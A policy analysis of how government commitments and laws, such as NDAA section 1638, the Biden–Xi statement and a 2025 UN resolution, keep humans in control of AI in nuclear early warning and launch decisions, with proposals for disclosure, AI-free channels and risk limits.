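Governments could require tests of warning software by law, or promise one another to carry them out. Most of their public promises are simpler commitments to keep people, rather than machines, in charge at some point between a warning and a launch. The exact wording matters because a promise that covers only the launch decision leaves a government free to automate everything before it.

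### Deciding, or also informing and executing

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the stages before the decision, and "executing" covers carrying it out. The three governments take for granted that a leader makes the decision itself. As Shanahan notes, the paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise should apply equally to older software that follows written rules.

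In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only decision selection. China or the United States could let software detect an attack, judge its size and send the launch order, and still keep the promise if a person chose the response. Shanahan says the agreement shows a consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch, but the quoted words don't mention execution.

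India also uses the narrow wording. Its delegate told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" but made no pledge about using AI for warning.

The broad wording is hard to apply. Detecting a launch is surely critical to informing a president, yet satellites detect launches without a person taking part. If the promise required a person at every critical step, the United States would have been breaking it when it signed. The three governments must therefore mean something looser, perhaps that a person checks the result at some point. Under that reading, a crew that only watched the software and could interrupt it might count as "involvement". The promise covers analysis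 but doesn't set a level of automation for it.

General Cotton's 2025 assurance to the Senate that AI would stay subordinate to human authority is even looser. It doesn't mention any particular stage, so a system that did all the analysis would satisfy it.

More governments might have adopted the broad wording if it had stayed in the US State Department's political declaration on responsible military use of AI. An early draft included the clause on informing and executing as a recommended practice. According to Shanahan, the final declaration omits it and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. He doesn't explain why the clause was dropped.

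### Section 1638

Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025 sets the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode, a campaign group, says it helped develop the provision. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

In the first part of the section, Congress gives its opinion that AI could make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, provided the military takes care not to expose its most critical systems. The second part states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, which include how weapons function, how forces validate messages from their commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

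All three safeguards belong to action implementation. Read literally, the policy requires human action in carrying out the president's decision but doesn't limit how far software may shape that decision. Encode's announcement and AGORA's summary both describe the section as protecting human decision-making, which is broader than its wording. However, the phrase "decisions by the President" arguably already implies a human decision, which is probably what Congress meant.

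In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, software authorizes a response that the president approved in advance. If missile crews then turned their keys as usual, a lawyer could argue that the system complied with section 1638 because the president had made the decision months earlier and the crews had supplied the positive human actions. Congress would probably object, but the text doesn't clearly rule out that reading.

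Encode reads the section as allowing AI in early warning. The section mentions the security of warning networks, which could mean protecting them from hackers rather than using AI to interpret sensor data, but it doesn't forbid using AI for interpretation. It also doesn't assign anyone to check compliance or require the Pentagon to report to Congress.

The proposed Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is about launch, as its name indicates. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* is about research and doesn't directly concern any of the four stages. It lets the National Nuclear Security Administration support outside national-security AI work if the agency recovers its full costs and the work doesn't interfere with the agency's mission.

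### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, covers more of the stages. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

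The preamble addresses analysis, warning that AI-driven decision-making could distort the environment in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond. But the most specific request to governments is about who initiates the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Oversight" may also require less than "involvement". A crew on the loop, which General O'Shaughnessy favoured for missile detection, could plausibly claim to oversee the system without approving each warning.

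The preamble quotes both the Biden–Xi wording and the British and French version of the broader promise, without comment on the difference. The table uses each text's literal wording.

| Commitment | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered if "critical to informing" | Covered if "critical to informing" | Human decision assumed | Covered if "critical to executing" | Political promise |
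| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Political promise |
| Cotton's testimony, March 2025 | No stage named | No stage named | Human authority in general terms | No stage named | Statement by a commander |
| Political declaration on military AI, final text | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | Political promise |
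| Section 1638, US act for 2025 | AI encouraged for network security | No limit | Human decision assumed | Covered | National policy, with no checking procedure |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | General oversight | General oversight | No autonomous initiation | General oversight | Not binding |
| India's statement, October 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Political statement |

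Analysis has the weakest protection. The laws and pledges that cover it at all are worded so generally that governments could disagree about whether a particular program complied.

### Why nuclear states voted no

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. France, Israel and North Korea were among the eight opponents in that vote. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

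In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution didn't adequately reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their promise about informing and executing decisions. Japan, which abstained, also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

This objection has some basis. The only benefits of AI mentioned in the resolution concern disarmament, where AI might help verify that states are keeping their promises. The resolution doesn't mention that better software could prevent a false alarm. Switzerland voted in favour but made a similar criticism, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also thought the text neglected what is specific to ensuring human control of nuclear weapons.

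However, the resolution doesn't ban AI in warning or any other part of NC3. A government could use AI to reduce false alarms and still meet the demand for human control and oversight. The omission of such benefits is therefore a better reason to want a different preamble than to reject the demand, especially since the three governments had already promised something similar.

Switzerland abstained on a paragraph that listed malfunction, exploitation and intrusion among AI's limitations, because it thought the wording mixed general digital risks with ones specific to AI. The distinction is reasonable, since a chip with no connection to AI caused the June 1980 false alarms. That case also suggests that a rule limited to AI would miss some of the faults that have misled warning centres.

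The United States has a broader objection to international rules. It said that a separate resolution on military AI risked beginning a move towards a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the US vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with this outlook. France and Britain neither opposed the military AI resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection to the nuclear one seems more specific.

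Some supporters thought the nuclear resolution was too weak. Egypt objected to calling the risks "possible", because it considered them real. It also regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition during the negotiations, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back". This suggests that weakening the text further might not have won the nuclear states over.

Countries have also failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous conventional weapons. At a conference in November 2026, around 100 countries backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a promise of more talks on possible rules within two years. Those talks concern machines that choose and attack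 targets, where the case for a human decision is easiest to explain. A binding rule about software that only interprets data would probably be harder to agree on. Shanahan thinks even a formal treaty against AI authorizing or executing nuclear launches is unlikely in the near term.

Governments may make more progress on communicating about incidents. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) mentions a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Axios reported that month that the two countries' next exchange on AI was due by November. An alert system wouldn't decide which tasks belong to people, but it would give warning officers evidence from outside their own sensors and software if they could use it to ask about a suspicious launch within minutes. They would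 have to weigh the answer knowing that the other side could lie.

### Disclosure and a channel without AI

A rule that covered the analysis stage could start with the disclosure of AI use that Shanahan recommends. He also wants studies of how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous.

A government could do this without revealing anything to an adversary. Its own inspectors could compare intelligence reports with the usage records of official AI services to find reports that lacked a required label. They would have more trouble finding an analyst who had used a chatbot on a private phone. The label would also have to be carried over each time a later report quoted or summarised an earlier one.

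Disclosing the use of AI doesn't require anyone to separate analysis from selection, because the same "AI-assisted" label can go on a threat assessment and on a proposed response. But if nearly every report carried the label, officers would soon ignore it. A more useful label would identify which conclusions rested only on a model's output. For example, "satellite images confirm the launchers moved; a language model inferred the reason" would show a commander which conclusion needs more evidence.

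Another rule would keep one warning channel free of AI, so that crews could compare the AI's output with an assessment that didn't depend on it. The rule would need a narrow definition of AI, because some analysts count any rule-based program as AI, and no modern warning system could work without such programs. A practical version would ban machine learning from one route between the sensors and the crew. In the United States, where much warning software still follows written rules, this might mostly mean keeping the old system running beside the new one.

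The people would have to be separate too, so the government would need a second team or would have to hide the AI's score until the crew had entered its own assessment.

Domestic inspectors could check such a channel fairly well by reading its code and by switching off the AI during an exercise to see whether warnings still reached the crew. Foreign inspectors would need to know how the warning network fitted together, which would also help them plan an attack on it. AI could still have some influence on an AI-free channel, for instance if officers were expecting an attack that week because an intelligence model had predicted one.

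### Limits on risk

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan have proposed numerical risk thresholds. An advantage of this approach is that a limit on the total risk wouldn't depend on the stage where an error occurred. In a simple form,

yearly chance of a mistaken launch = a × b

where a is the chance in a year that the system falsely reports an attack with high confidence, and b is the chance that people then launch. Suppose a government set a limit of one in a million. If a were one in 100, b could be no higher than one in 10,000. These numbers are invented.

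But nobody can measure b that precisely. Even 30 serious false alarms without a launch would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that b was below about one in ten. A government could therefore install software that produced ten times as many false reports and still claim to meet the limit, by assuming that the president would be ten times less likely to believe them. An inspector would have no good way to disprove this assumption.

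A limit on a single channel's false alarms would regulate analysis directly. It would also be easier to test, because engineers could run the new software alongside the old and count the false alarms from each. A government would have to record its false alarms honestly, and it might refuse to publish them in case an adversary learned which signals caused them. An independent office with security clearance could check the records and publish only whether the software had passed.

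The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that US agencies set up a more general system of assessment. The memo has no thresholds or pass marks because the framework has yet to be written. STRATCOM, the nuclear security agency and several Pentagon offices would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

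The proposed framework would cover how often a model invents information, how operators behave when they use it, and how well it withstands attack. It would set stricter requirements for systems whose failure could lead directly to escalation. Software that models how warheads age, for instance, would face less scrutiny than early warning or decision support. The memo puts warning and decision support in the same high-risk group, which sensibly avoids a dispute over the boundary between them.

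The memo would bring the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal. These offices would add technical knowledge but not much independence, because they want the new systems they would help to judge. Congress could ask to see how each system had scored. A foreign government could read the published method, but the test data and results would probably be secret.

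The Federation of American Scientists also cites section 1638 and argues that keeping a human in the loop doesn't address all the challenges AI presents. Its proposal would let officials test some of what the section leaves out.

### Telling analysis from selection in software

A law could allow AI to analyse an attack but ban it from choosing a response. One officer's choice often becomes information for another officer, so the law's drafters would have to specify whose choice they meant. If the law protected the president's choice, inspectors could begin by checking what the software displayed to the president. It would be allowed to display "Attack, 94 percent" but not "launch option B".

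This wouldn't cover every case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program reports that warheads will reach the missile silos in 12 minutes and that the largest prepared response takes 10 minutes to carry out. The program hasn't recommended anything, but the president learns that only two minutes remain to order that response. An accurate estimate can put as much pressure on a president as a recommendation, and banning such estimates would deprive the president of important information.

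The design of the program also affects what inspectors can check. If engineers train a single neural network to go straight from sensor data to a suggested response, it may contain no separate assessment to examine. If they build separate programs for assessment and response, inspectors can record what passes between them. General-purpose language models are even harder to check, because an officer could ask the same model to summarise the evidence and then ask it what to do. A rule would therefore have to cover the questions people asked, and someone would have to review the records.

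A better rule might regulate how the programs connect. For example, it could require warning software to send its assessment only to a person, who would have to approve it before any response-planning software received it. Inspectors could test this in an exercise by feeding the warning software data from a simulated attack. If the response options changed before anyone had approved the assessment, analysis would be affecting selection without a human check.

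This would fit Hart and Goldwater's recommendation to keep the warning judgment and the response under separate commands. It would add delay, and the person might approve every assessment without thinking. Inspectors would also have to repeat the test after updates, since a small change to the software could reconnect the two programs. Still, unlike the phrase "human control", this is a specific requirement that a government could enforce at home.

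### What another country could check

The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons. The argument over Perimeter supports this. Researchers who have interviewed its designers and read Soviet documents still disagree about how much its crew decided, and an inspector would normally have far less evidence.

Human control may be easiest to demonstrate at the execution stage. A state could show visitors a launch centre where two people had to turn keys, although it might have other launch centres or change the equipment later. Human control of analysis is probably the hardest to demonstrate, because visitors to a launch centre could not see whether a person or a program had assessed the warning. An honest demonstration of the software would also show an adversary how to deceive it.

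Governments could publish less sensitive information, such as the level of approval they require at each stage and how they test crews without AI, or exchange accounts of past false alarms. None of this would prove compliance, but a government that later changed its policy would have to explain the change or contradict its published position. Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, so even partial information might be worth having.

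This work has some institutional support. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security in 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, none of which voted for the General Assembly's resolution. Its director, Robin Geiss, told the Associated Press and other reporters that AI was entering early warning and intelligence gathering, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". But the United States voted in 2025 against a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, citing the cost.

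Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The connection rule could be one such safeguard. The United States and China could each promise to keep every attack assessment out of response-planning software until a named officer had approved the assessment. Neither could verify the other's promise without access to secret systems, but each could test its own compliance. The promise would also cover a step that the Biden–Xi statement leaves out.
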